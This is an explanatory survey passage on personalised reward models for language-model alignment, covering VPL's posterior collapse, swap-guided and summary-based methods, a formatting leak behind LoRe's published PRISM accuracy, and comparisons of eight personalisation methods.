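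Two further checks are more reassuring. VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the answers given to the encoder were wrong. And when every user cared about honesty, VPL scored 77.2% and the pooled model 77.0%, so the extra machinery did no harm when there was nothing to personalise. (Dong and colleagues later included VPL in a comparison of eight methods.)

### When the reward model ignores the vector

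The encoder can avoid the KL penalty by outputting the standard normal for every person. The vector is then noise, and the reward model does best by ignoring it. Once the reward model ignores the vector, making it informative doesn't improve the predictions. The result is a pooled model with some unused parts. This failure, known as posterior collapse, also occurs in other models with hidden vectors. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports it in VPL.

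They suggest two causes. The vector is unreliable early in training because it is difficult to compress varied and noisy comparisons into one vector. The reward model also receives the full prompt and response, which let it predict many choices without any information about the user.

A strong penalty makes collapse more likely but can't fully explain it. In Kim and Kim's experiments, $\beta$ was as low as 0.0000003, and VPL still collapsed on both UltraFeedback datasets. At ten times that value, a vector with 1,024 entries, each contributing 2.3 before multiplication by $\beta$, would add a penalty of only 0.007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing on one comparison. But if the reward model has already learned to ignore the vector, even a tiny penalty will gradually pull the encoder's output towards the standard normal.

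Collapse is easy to miss, because training still produces a reward model with respectable accuracy. Kim and Kim use three tests for it:

- **Active units:** count the entries of the vector whose mean varies noticeably between users. If there are none, the encoder gives everybody the same description.
- **Swapped choices:** exchange the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons. A working encoder should describe this opposite user differently.
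- **Random vectors:** replace $z$ with a draw from the standard normal. If the predictions barely change, the reward model isn't using $z$.

A model that passes the first test still needs to be compared with a pooled model. On UF-P-2, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and a better choice of $\beta$, 88% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the pooled model. The vector varied between users but barely improved the predictions, perhaps because it reflected the topics of their comparisons instead of their preferences.

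### Learning from swapped choices

When VPL worked on Pets, Kim and Kim noticed that swapping a user's choices reversed the sign of the encoder's mean and left its variance about the same. Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave this way. If $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the means and log-variances for the real comparisons, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ are those for the swapped ones, SPL adds a small multiple of

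$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big)$$

to the loss. Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, so an encoder that outputs the same nonzero mean before and after the swap gets the maximum penalty from the first part, while one that reverses it gets none. This forces the vector to depend on what the user chose, though not necessarily in a way that predicts other choices.

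SPL also changes the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution has a single peak, which may be too simple to describe someone's possible preferences. SPL passes each draw through two steps of the form

$$z_k=m_k(z_{k-1},c_d)+s_k(z_{k-1},c_s)\odot z_{k-1},$$

where $m_k$ shifts the vector and $s_k$ stretches each entry. The encoder produces a further vector, $c$ for the real comparisons and $c'$ for the swapped ones. Half their difference, $c_d=(c-c')/2$, changes sign when the choices are swapped and controls the shift. Half their sum, $c_s=(c+c')/2$, stays the same and controls the stretching. Finally, the reward model uses $z$ to rescale and shift the features of each response, which lets it rely more on $z$ when the user's preferences are clear.

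Kim and Kim trained each method with three seeds. The table gives average accuracy and its standard deviation, again for simulated users.

| Dataset | Llama model | Pooled | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.5% ± 2.4 | 99.7% ± 0.4 | 100% ± 0.0 |
| Pets | 8B | 60.7% ± 0.5 | 75.3% ± 0.6 | 100% ± 0.0 |
| UF-P-2 | 3B | 62.3% ± 0.0 | 62.4% ± 0.2 | 63.3% ± 0.1 |
| UF-P-2 | 8B | 62.6% ± 0.0 | 62.7% ± 0.2 | 63.7% ± 0.2 |
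| UF-P-4 | 3B | 57.1% ± 0.0 | 57.0% ± 0.1 | 61.6% ± 0.0 |
| UF-P-4 | 8B | 57.4% ± 0.3 | 57.1% ± 0.1 | 62.2% ± 0.1 |

On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of $\beta$ tested, while 77% to 96% of SPL's units were active. SPL's gain of more than four points there is convincing because it is many times the variation between seeds and, with 12,084 test comparisons, about seven standard errors, even without pairing.

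The one-point gain on UF-P-2 is less certain. It would persist if the models were retrained, but with 6,042 test comparisons it is only 1.2 standard errors in an unpaired analysis. Kim and Kim also don't report the accuracy of a model that knows each user's type, so one point could be most of the possible gain or a small part of it.

These UF-P-2 scores aren't comparable with Poddar and colleagues' 74.8%. Kim and Kim's version has about 28,000 training examples per type of user instead of about 4,000. It also probably includes many pairs on which the users agree, since a pooled model scores 62% on it.

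It isn't clear how much the swap loss contributes. Removing it lowered accuracy on UF-P-4 from 61.6% to 58.5% with the smaller Llama model, but only from 62.2% to 62.1% with the larger one. Replacing the two-step transformation with a standard version that doesn't separate $c_d$ from $c_s$ lowered accuracy by about two points with both models.

### Describing preferences in words

*Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vector with a short text. In this method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), a language model summarizes what a person likes based on a few of their past comparisons, usually in under 50 words. The reward model takes this summary as input along with the prompt and response.

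An ordinary language model often summarises the wrong things. For one user in Pets, it wrote that the user prefers "short, factual information" and didn't mention cats or dogs. PLUS therefore trains the summariser by reinforcement learning:

1. The summariser reads a user's past comparisons and writes a summary $z$.
2. The reward model uses $z$ to predict another choice by the same user.
3. The summariser's reward is the log-probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice, $\log\sigma(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z))$.
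4. The reward model trains on the same choice with the usual loss, so it learns to use the summaries as they change.

A summary that leads to a 90% probability for the right choice earns −0.11, while one that leaves the reward model guessing earns −0.69.

| Dataset | Qwen reward model | Pooled | VPL | PLUS | Told the user's type | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.5B | 44.1% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 3 |
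| UF-P-2 | 0.5B | 58.1% | 58.4% | 69.4% | 69.0% | 3 |
| UF-P-2 | 3B | 58.75% | 57.15% | 69.85% | 68.95% | 1 |
| UF-P-4 | 0.5B | 52.7% | 55.3% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 1 |
| UF-P-4 | 3B | 56.25% | 58.10% | 62.45% | 73.05% | 1 |

Nam and colleagues say that PLUS improves on the pooled model by 11% to 77%. The 11% comes from UF-P-4 with the 3B reward model, where accuracy rose 6.2 points from the pooled model's 56.25%, so the percentages are relative. The 77% must come from Pets, since no other gain is close to that size, but it doesn't match the accuracies given there. Accuracy on Pets rose from 44.1% to 99.8%, a relative gain of 126%. A relative gain of 77% would require a pooled accuracy of about 56%.

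Pets is weak evidence for PLUS, because both VPL and a reward model with the user's past comparisons in its prompt scored 100% on it. UF-P-2 is much more informative. Over three runs, PLUS beat both VPL and the pooled model by 11 points and did as well as a model that knew the user's type. On UF-P-4, PLUS recovered only about half of the possible gain with the smaller reward model and a bit over a third with the larger one.

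### New users, readability and data

The "new" users in the UltraFeedback tests have the same few types of preference as the users in the training data. Nam and colleagues ran a harder test, training on people who like cats or dogs and testing on people who like birds or rabbits. Over three runs, PLUS averaged 93.7% and VPL 44.8%. Summaries from an untrained summariser gave 85.8%, so most of PLUS's advantage comes from using text at all. The standard deviation was 4 points for both kinds of summary, so three runs are too few to establish that training the summariser helped here.

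Results with real people are much less encouraging. Nam and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 PRISM participants and tested them on new conversations with those participants and on 308 other people. The researchers report one score per method, with no measure of spread.

| Reward model | New conversations, same people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Distribution of scores, no user information | 61.8% | 65.3% |
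| VPL | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Untrained summaries | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| User's own survey answers | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS beat the pooled model by 3.1 points for people it had trained on and lost to it by 3.2 points for new people. With about 1,000 test comparisons, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so neither difference is conclusive. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which doesn't personalise, scored best for new people. Nam and colleagues think PRISM has too little data for such varied preferences. Kim and Kim didn't test SPL on real people.

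PLUS's summaries can also help a model that wasn't trained with them. Adding them to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting the new people's choices from 65.9% to 72.1%. But GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or without them, so using a better model helped more than personalising. The published summaries mostly describe widely shared tastes, such as a preference for detailed, balanced answers. Giving GPT-4o another person's summary would show how much of its gain came from personalisation.

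When GPT-4o had the summaries, its answers also beat its default answers 72% of the time. However, the reward model that uses people's survey answers judged these comparisons, and it predicted new people's actual choices only 62.3% of the time.

A user could read and correct a text summary, which is impossible with a vector of 1,024 numbers. Nam and colleagues suggest this but didn't test whether people recognise themselves in their summaries, or whether editing a summary changes the rewards as expected. A readable summary may not contain everything the reward model is using. On UF-P-2, a 3B reward model trained on GPT-4o's summaries reached only 59.3%, ten points less than with PLUS's summaries. GPT-4o may have missed what mattered, or the trained summariser may have developed wording that has a special meaning for its own reward model.

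VPL and SPL need pairs of responses with the user's choice marked, and SPL's advantage shrinks when it has few of them. With two to four comparisons per user instead of up to eight, SPL scored 58.1% on UF-P-4 with the 3B Llama model, against 56.9% for the pooled model. PLUS used two to four past examples on the UltraFeedback datasets and three on PRISM. It also worked without the rejected responses, scoring 68.3% on UF-P-2, compared with 69.4% when they were included. Nam and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary chat logs would be enough, but the responses in that test were ones the user had preferred to an alternative, whereas a chat log contains the chatbot's responses whether or not the user liked them.

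## Low-rank reward models and a corrected accuracy result

On real people's choices in PRISM, neither VPL nor PLUS clearly beat models that don't personalise. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRe, a simpler method, did no better than the off-the-shelf reward model it started from once a formatting error in its released code was fixed. The code had formatted chosen and rejected responses differently, so a model could tell them apart without learning anything about preferences. Before this correction, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had reported 71% accuracy for people absent from the training data, using fewer than four comparisons from each, compared with 61% for a pooled model.

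### Mixtures of shared rewards

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, gives every user a mixture of the same few rewards. It starts from Skywork-Reward, an open reward model, and uses the frozen network below the final layer to turn each prompt and response into a vector $e(x,y)$ of 4,096 numbers. It then learns $K$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each of which could serve as a reward model by itself, and a set of weights for each user:

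$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,v_k^\top e(x,y),\qquad w_{uk}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}=1.$$

Suppose responses A and B get rewards of 2 and 0 in the first direction, and −1 and 1 in the second. A user who weights the directions 0.8 and 0.2 gets a reward of 1.4 from A and 0.2 from B, and picks A 77% of the time. A user with the weights reversed gets −0.4 from A and 0.8 from B, and picks B 77% of the time.

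LoRe is the linear version of Park and colleagues' shared representation, with the added restriction that weights can't be negative. It therefore can't represent someone who prefers B to A if every direction scores A higher. Representing two people with opposite tastes takes two directions that point opposite ways. With only one direction, everyone's weight is 1 and LoRe is a pooled model.

LoRe fits the directions and the weights together during training, and counts each person equally no matter how many comparisons they supplied. For a new person, it keeps the directions fixed and fits only the $K$ weights. With ten directions and 643 users, LoRe learns about 47,000 parameters, compared with 2.4 million for the version of VPL that Bose and colleagues ran.

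### Three related methods

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposed nearly the same model, called PReF, a month earlier. Its user weights can be negative, and a penalty keeps them small. Fitting weights and directions together is unstable because each depends on the other, so PReF starts from a singular value decomposition of the table of users' choices, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the table. Over ten seeds, results varied much more with random starting values.

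PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user, selecting the pair of responses for which the plausible weights give the most different predictions. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

The decomposition needs many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM participants didn't do, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate the participants and label the data. They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred PReF's personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. The volunteers didn't compare their own personalised answers with answers tailored to someone else, so part of the gain could come from qualities that everyone likes.

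In PAL, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), each user has an ideal point in a learned space and prefers responses closer to it. The ideal point is a mixture of a few shared prototypes, with the same restriction on the weights as in LoRe. A second version makes the user's preferred direction depend on the prompt. In tests on Reddit summaries, PAL reached 92.8% accuracy for users in the training data and 91.6% for new ones, but the preferences were artificial, with a majority always choosing the longer summary and a minority the shorter one.

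*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines LoRe's mixtures with an encoder like VPL's, which outputs a distribution for each user. Each shared reward also has a distribution in the same space, and the reward gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's.

Their loss also takes account of disagreement between the shared rewards. If $m$ is the weighted average of the reward gaps and $s^2$ their weighted variance, the predicted probability is

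$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

Suppose a user weights two rewards equally, and one puts A ahead by 3 while the other puts B ahead by 1. A's average lead is 1, which would normally give a 73% chance of choosing A. The variance of the two gaps is 4, which lowers the prediction to 65%.

### The published results and two attempts to reproduce them

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. They used 1,286 people from PRISM, half for training and half as new users, and the 40 raters from the Reddit data who had at least 50 comparisons each. The third dataset, PersonalLLM, simulates each user's preferences by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models, so LoRe's main assumption holds there by design. The table gives average accuracy over 20 random splits. The Reddit results use 150 training comparisons per rater, and the PersonalLLM results use the most varied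 of three populations.

| | PRISM, same people | PRISM, new people | Reddit | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 58.8% | 57.3% | 56.8% | 77.3% |
| Pooled | 64.0% | 61.0% | 63.7% | 86.4% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% | 86.5% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 64.1% | 85.7% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% | 93.8% |

The base reward model is Skywork-Reward without further training. For new people in PRISM, LoRe beat the pooled model by ten points, and everything else did worse than pooling.

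Two other teams ran LoRe while testing their own methods. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used Skywork embeddings, PRISM and 20 random splits. Lee and colleagues trained all of a much smaller language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with five seeds that also changed the splits. The next table shows how many points LoRe scored above or below the pooled model, averaged over old and new users.

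| Dataset | Original paper | Re-run with Skywork | Re-run with Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | +8.5 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Reddit, 100 comparisons per rater | +5.6 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per rater | +2.8 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | +7.4 | | −1.4 |

LoRe's lead disappeared on PRISM and shrank on Reddit. A small gain on Reddit is still plausible, since both teams found one. The PersonalLLM result is less informative about LoRe's published version because Lee and colleagues used a very different network.

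The paper's own method scored 61.8% on PRISM, 1.7 points above the pooled model's 60.1%, a gap well outside the variation between seeds. But this gain may not come from personalising. Replacing the new loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy to 58.2%, below the pooled model, and the new loss could help by discouraging overconfident predictions in general. The method's lead over PAL was also largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison from each new user. One comparison gives very little information about a person, so some of that lead probably reflects better shared rewards.

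### Brackets around the rejected responses

Eldagla and colleagues found the cause of LoRe's high scores when they tried to use its released code as a baseline. The preprocessing script stored each chosen response as text but each rejected response as a Python list. When the script inserted the responses into the reward model's chat format, the rejected ones had square brackets and quotation marks around them.

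If the brackets shift an embedding by roughly the same vector $b$ each time, the difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings becomes

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{text}} - b,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{text}}$ is the difference due to the responses themselves. A reward that points along $-b$ then puts the chosen response ahead in almost every pair. The same shift occurs in the test data, so the reward predicts held-out choices just as well. Eldagla and colleagues saw all of LoRe's directions converge on this one.

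When both responses were formatted as text, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the base reward model's. Eldagla and colleagues also removed 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected response. The original script had written each missing response as a pair of empty brackets.

The error concerns PRISM, and Eldagla and colleagues had to recompute their PRISM embeddings because of it. The *LoRe* code on GitHub has separate preprocessing scripts for the Reddit and PersonalLLM data, so the error may not affect those results. Community Alignment, the other dataset in the re-examination, was not in the *LoRe* paper.

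Eldagla and colleagues say that LoRe's authors told them in private correspondence that the error had affected the published accuracies. LoRe's authors do not seem to have published a correction or reply as of early December 2026.

It is unclear how the error produced the published 71%. The brackets are the same for every user, so a pooled model should learn to detect them as easily as LoRe does. In the released code, the pooled baseline is LoRe with a single direction, trained on the same data. Both should score about 98%, but the paper reports 62.5% for the pooled baseline and 71.0% for LoRe. The published figures may come from a different version of the code. The private correspondence supports discarding the 71%, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

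The code had a second fault. It was supposed to extract the final layer of Skywork-Reward, both as a baseline and as a direction to keep LoRe's rewards close to, but it loaded the network without that layer and used one column of an unrelated internal layer instead. Eldagla and colleagues corrected this too, but the baseline may be wrong in any experiment that used the uncorrected code.

### Why repeating the runs could not reveal the error

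Bose and colleagues' results looked very solid by the usual standard. On PRISM, LoRe beat the pooled model by 8.5 points, which is about 28 standard errors if the 20 random splits count as independent runs. A thousand splits would have made the lead look even more certain.

But the brackets introduced a systematic error. Every seed and every split used the same badly formatted responses, and new raters' comparisons would have gone through the same script. Repetition makes an average more precise, but it could not correct this error.

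The quickest way to catch such an error is to print a few chosen and rejected responses exactly as the model receives them, after formatting. Training a very simple model on features such as length and punctuation also helps. On the faulty data, a count of square brackets would have predicted nearly every choice. Eldagla and colleagues did a similar check for length on Community Alignment, where picking the response with more words was right only 50.8% of the time.

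Shuffling the labels can also expose a leak, but only if it is done before preprocessing. Eldagla and colleagues reversed each pair at random, refitted their model and got 50.6% on PRISM, the expected result. That test would have given about 50% on the faulty data too, because reversing a pair after computing its embeddings leaves the brackets on the same response, which is then labelled "rejected" only half the time. If the labels had been shuffled in the raw file instead, the preprocessing script would have put brackets around whichever response was now labelled "rejected", and accuracy would have stayed near 98% even though the labels were random.

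Another useful control is to score each person's choices with somebody else's weights. On the faulty data, this would have barely lowered accuracy, because brackets identify the rejected response for everyone. That result would have shown that the high accuracy did not come from individual preferences, even if the cause was still unknown.

An accuracy of 98% should also have looked suspicious, because people aren't that consistent. An error that produced a plausible figure like 71% wouldn't stand out, so finding it would take an independent implementation.

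### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

Eldagla and colleagues wanted to know what a reward model has learned about people in general, as opposed to particular users. LoRe mixes the two, because each user has one set of weights that contains both. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), splits the weights into a part $\bar w$ that everyone shares and a personal deviation $\delta_u$:

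$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u).$$

The columns of the matrix $V$ are the shared directions. The weights can be negative, so a single direction is enough to represent two people with opposite tastes. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\,\|V\bar w\|^2+\lambda_\delta\,\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N}\|V\delta_u\|^2,$$

which penalises large shared rewards and large personal deviations separately. The penalties also settle how to divide the weights. Without them, one could subtract the same amount from $\bar w$ and add it to everyone's $\delta_u$ without changing any reward.

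Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a pooled model with the reward direction $V\bar w$, which Eldagla and colleagues call the population direction. Comparing its accuracy with the full model's shows how much the personal terms contribute. This isolates their effect better than comparing two separately trained methods, because the pooled and full models have the same shared part.

They used Skywork embeddings again. They sampled 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, and held out whole conversation turns for validation and testing. They also used 1,029 people from PRISM, who had far less data each.

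### What the personal terms contributed

On Community Alignment, RBD scored 3.0 points above the base reward model's 64.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across five seeds and ranks of five or more. The whole gain came from the population direction. Adding the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

The penalty could have caused this result by suppressing the personal terms. But Eldagla and colleagues tried nine values of $\lambda_\delta$, including zero, and the personal terms made no clear difference at any of them. With no penalty, some shared preferences could move into the personal terms, but that would make those terms look more useful. The personal terms also didn't help the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

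The standard deviation of 0.19 points doesn't include the sampling error from the test set of about 9,000 pairs. If the personal terms changed the model's prediction on 5% of those pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.24 points, and the 90% interval would run from roughly −0.5 to 0.3 points. An equivalence test with a margin of one point would then support the claim that the personal terms made no important difference for these users.

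The team then fitted the shared part to 140 users and learned only $\delta_u$ for 60 new ones, with three seeds. The population direction alone gave 66.6%, 2.9 points above the base reward model.

| Pairs from each new user | Accuracy with personal terms | Change from population direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

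Personalising made predictions slightly worse on average at every amount of data. With five or ten pairs, the weights probably fit chance features of those pairs.

On PRISM, a user's own fitted direction predicted that user's choices no better than another user's direction did. But the population direction improved on the base reward model, scoring 63.3% against 59.0% in one run.

LoRe scored 3.2 points below the base reward model on Community Alignment. It got 99.5% of its training pairs right but only about 61% of test pairs, so it had mostly memorised the training data. RBD got 72.5% of training pairs and about 67% of test pairs right. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe without the regularisation that pulls it towards the base reward model, and they describe this as the setting most favourable to LoRe. That can't be right for this dataset, because strong enough regularisation would have reproduced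 the base reward model and scored three points higher. The comparison mainly shows how much regularisation matters when a model has 4,096 features, and it is not good evidence that RBD's split predicts choices better than a well-tuned LoRe would.

The population direction is also specific to its dataset. The one from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the base reward model's 63.6%. A direction fitted on Community Alignment generalises well to other users in that dataset. When the team split 941 users into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with an accuracy within 0.2 points of that half's own direction.

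### Variation between starting points

Before these experiments, Eldagla and colleagues tried 33 combinations of learning rate and penalties. Changing only the initial values moved validation accuracy up or down by about 3 points, whereas neighbouring settings differed by about 0.1. If each setting had started from different random values, the most accurate of the 33 runs would have looked about 6 points better than it was, according to Hu and Tang's formula with 3 points as the standard deviation.

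Every setting therefore started from the same initial values. This prevents a setting from looking better because of a luckier start, but the best setting from one starting point may not be the best from another. The choice of setting hardly matters here because the true differences are only 0.1 points.

After 10,000 training steps on the 941 users, the final models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.03 points across ten seeds, a hundredth of the figure in the tuning runs. Many of the tuning runs may have stopped before the model had converged. A team can't use the run-to-run variation from one stage of a project to estimate it at another.

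### Could the method have found personal preferences?

Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in the data and checked whether RBD recovered them, because a null result means little if the method can't detect preferences that are present.

The artificial population had 60 users who liked and disliked different combinations of ten qualities, such as formatting. All the users judged the same pool of 1,200 responses written by a language model. For 37% of the pairs, at least two users made opposite choices. In one run, a single direction for everyone scored 52.2%, while each user's own direction scored 91.1%. Averaged over four seeds, users' own directions beat other users' directions by 40 points, compared with about zero on the real datasets.

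This test also shows how much LoRe's restriction can lower its score. With one direction, LoRe scored 50.9% and RBD scored 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe did about as well as RBD because it could use one for each side of a disagreement.

The other test used real PRISM embeddings. The team picked a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and then made half the users prefer responses further along that direction and the other half prefer responses further the opposite way. With about 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. PRISM therefore has enough data per person for RBD to find *some* personal preferences.

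But the planted preferences were very strong. The weakest one moved each pair's difference along the chosen direction by half the length of a typical difference. If differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a typical one would extend a sixty-fourth of its length along any given direction, so the planted signal was about 32 times as large as that. Real embeddings vary much more along some directions than others, but the test still provides little evidence about subtle preferences. The artificial users were also perfectly consistent, unlike real people. Testing weaker and noisier planted signals would show how small a preference RBD can detect.

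RBD could predict choices well without identifying exactly what each user wanted. Even in the artificial population, it matched only about half the users to the right planted direction.

### What the null result leaves open

Eldagla and colleagues tested two datasets with one underlying reward model. They say that weaker individual preferences, or ones that the embeddings represent differently, could still exist.

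The embeddings may be a serious limitation. Skywork-Reward was trained to score responses for people in general, so its last layer may contain little information about qualities people disagree on. Repeating the experiment with a general representation instead of a linear one would test this.

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that a small gain may be possible on PRISM. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns initial user weights that a single training step can adapt to a new person. Over 20 splits, it scored 64.9% on the same type of embeddings, half a point above the pooled model. (Their headline score of 65.3% uses embeddings from a newer version of Skywork-Reward.) Predicting each person's preferences with another person's weights would show whether the half-point gain comes from personalising.

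A small gain would also be easier to see on pairs where people disagree. Many people judged the same prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers could test only the pairs on which those people were evenly divided.

Some differences between people never affect pairwise accuracy. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used PRISM's ratings from 1 to 100 to fit a line for each person that converts a reward model's scores into that person's ratings. Because most people supply few ratings, the method moves each person's line towards the average line, and further when that person's estimate is noisier. This reduced the typical error in predicting ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Pairwise accuracy was 68.3% with or without the personal lines, since a line that slopes upwards can't change which of two responses scores higher.

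Part of this improvement remained even when Raj scrambled the reward scores, because some people give higher ratings than others. These differences are stable, but they mostly concern how people use a rating scale and would not justify giving two people different answers.

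## Eight personalisation methods compared on three datasets

Eldagla and colleagues found that personal terms did not help with real people but helped a great deal with artificial users whose preferences they had chosen. Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared eight methods on one dataset from five real raters and two from simulated users. They also measured how much the people in each dataset disagree, which helps explain the contrast.

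### How much disagreement each dataset contains

For each pair of responses, Dong and colleagues checked whether any user disagreed with the others, and whether at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. They also calculated how often the majority vote on each pair matched each user's own choice. The last measure is consistency, meaning how often a person would make the same choice again, which is unknown for the real raters.

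| | P-SOUPS | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 real | 8 simulated |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs where at least 30% dissent | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Majority vote matches each user | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Consistency | 100% | Unknown | 100% |

P-SOUPS assigns its users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The users split almost evenly on nearly every pair of responses, so even a perfect pooled model would barely beat guessing. A personal model could reach 100% accuracy, so personalisation could add at least 41 points for every user.

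Disagreement is common in PersonalLLM, but usually only one or two of the eight users differ from the majority. The percentages in the table imply that the majority vote matches users 74% to 85% of the time on average. One user agrees with the majority only 33% of the time, so a pooled model will usually be wrong about that user.

The TL;DR raters are the five most active, chosen in the same way as in Park and colleagues' experiment. Most pairs in that dataset have only one judgement, so the table's figures must come from the minority that several raters judged. If all five judged each of those pairs, the majority vote matches an individual rater's choice 85% of the time on average. This slightly overstates agreement, because the vote includes that rater's own choice. A majority vote of the other four would match the fifth about 77% of the time, counting ties as half right.

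Dong and colleagues think that people are unlikely to be more than 90% consistent. If so, an ideal personal model could beat an ideal pooled one by roughly 5 to 13 points on TL;DR. If the raters are only 80% consistent, there may be almost nothing to gain.

Their "room for personalisation" uses the accuracy of a trained pooled model as its lower limit, which can be misleading. That model scored 64% on TL;DR and 74% on PersonalLLM, so by this measure there are up to 26 points of room on both. But on TL;DR, a better pooled model would also correct most of the errors that make up those 26 points. The majority vote is a more useful lower limit because it estimates how well an ideal pooled model could do.

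### Accuracy by method

Two of the eight methods don't personalise. One is a ready-made reward model used without further training, and the other is a pooled model. The table shows accuracy with the largest training sets, which had 50,000 samples for P-SOUPS, 35,000 for TL;DR and 100,000 for PersonalLLM. Most of the models started from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Method | Information about the user | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
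|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | None | 51% | 65% | 62% |
| Pooled | None | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Retrieval | Three past choices on similar prompts, added to a language model's prompt | 48% | 49% | 51% |
| Conditional | An identifier added to the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| VPL | A vector inferred from past choices | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| GPO | A few past choices, fed to a small extra network | 51% | 59% | 81% |
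| Individual | A separate model for each user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| PRM | A learned vector for each user | 86% | 68% | 88% |

Personalized reward modeling (PRM) trains one network for all users. It fits each comparison with both the user's own vector and a generic vector shared by all users. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains an extra network on many users to predict a person's choices from a few examples.

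One model per person was a strong baseline, and only PRM beat it on the simulated users. PRM's shared learning added 6 points on both P-SOUPS and TL;DR, and 2 points on PersonalLLM. The paper's headline 36% difference between methods matches the gap between PRM and the conditional model on P-SOUPS, though retrieval scored two points lower than the conditional model.

On TL;DR, individual models scored two points below the pooled model. If the 35,000 comparisons are the total for all five raters, Stiennon and colleagues' results predict a similar loss from splitting the data by rater.

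Dong and colleagues report no repeated runs, seeds or error bars. The gaps of 30 points or more on P-SOUPS are large enough to be convincing without them. PRM's lead on TL;DR is also large compared with the run-to-run variation that Eisenstein and colleagues measured on the same task. But a two-point gap on TL;DR could easily be luck.

PRM's four-point lead over the pooled model on TL;DR may not come from personalisation. PRM used the training settings from its own paper, and the ready-made model scored 65% without training on these raters. Scoring the test comparisons with PRM's generic vector would be a good control, because it would turn the same trained network into a pooled model.

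On P-SOUPS, shared learning did worst when data were scarce. With 1,000 training samples, individual models scored 74% and PRM 55%. With 10,000 samples, PRM overtook them, scoring 83% to their 79%. A shared network has to learn to tell users apart before it can predict their conflicting choices, and 1,000 samples may be too few for that.

The averages also hide the results for the PersonalLLM user who usually disagrees with the majority. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of that user's choices, the user's individual model 71%, and PRM 57%. PRM had the best average, but for this user, who needed personalisation most, it achieved only about 60% of the individual model's improvement over the pooled model. Individual models did 2 and 5 points worse than the pooled model for two other users.

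VPL and the pooled model have the same accuracy, to two decimal places, for each of the eight users. VPL may have ignored its user vector, as Kim and Kim found in their experiments, or one row of the published table may be a copy of the other.

### New users

Dong and colleagues used only PersonalLLM to test methods on new users. They compared GPO with two simple alternatives: using the model of the most similar existing user, and training the pooled model further on the new user's comparisons.

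| Comparisons from the new user | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Most similar user's model | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled, trained further | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

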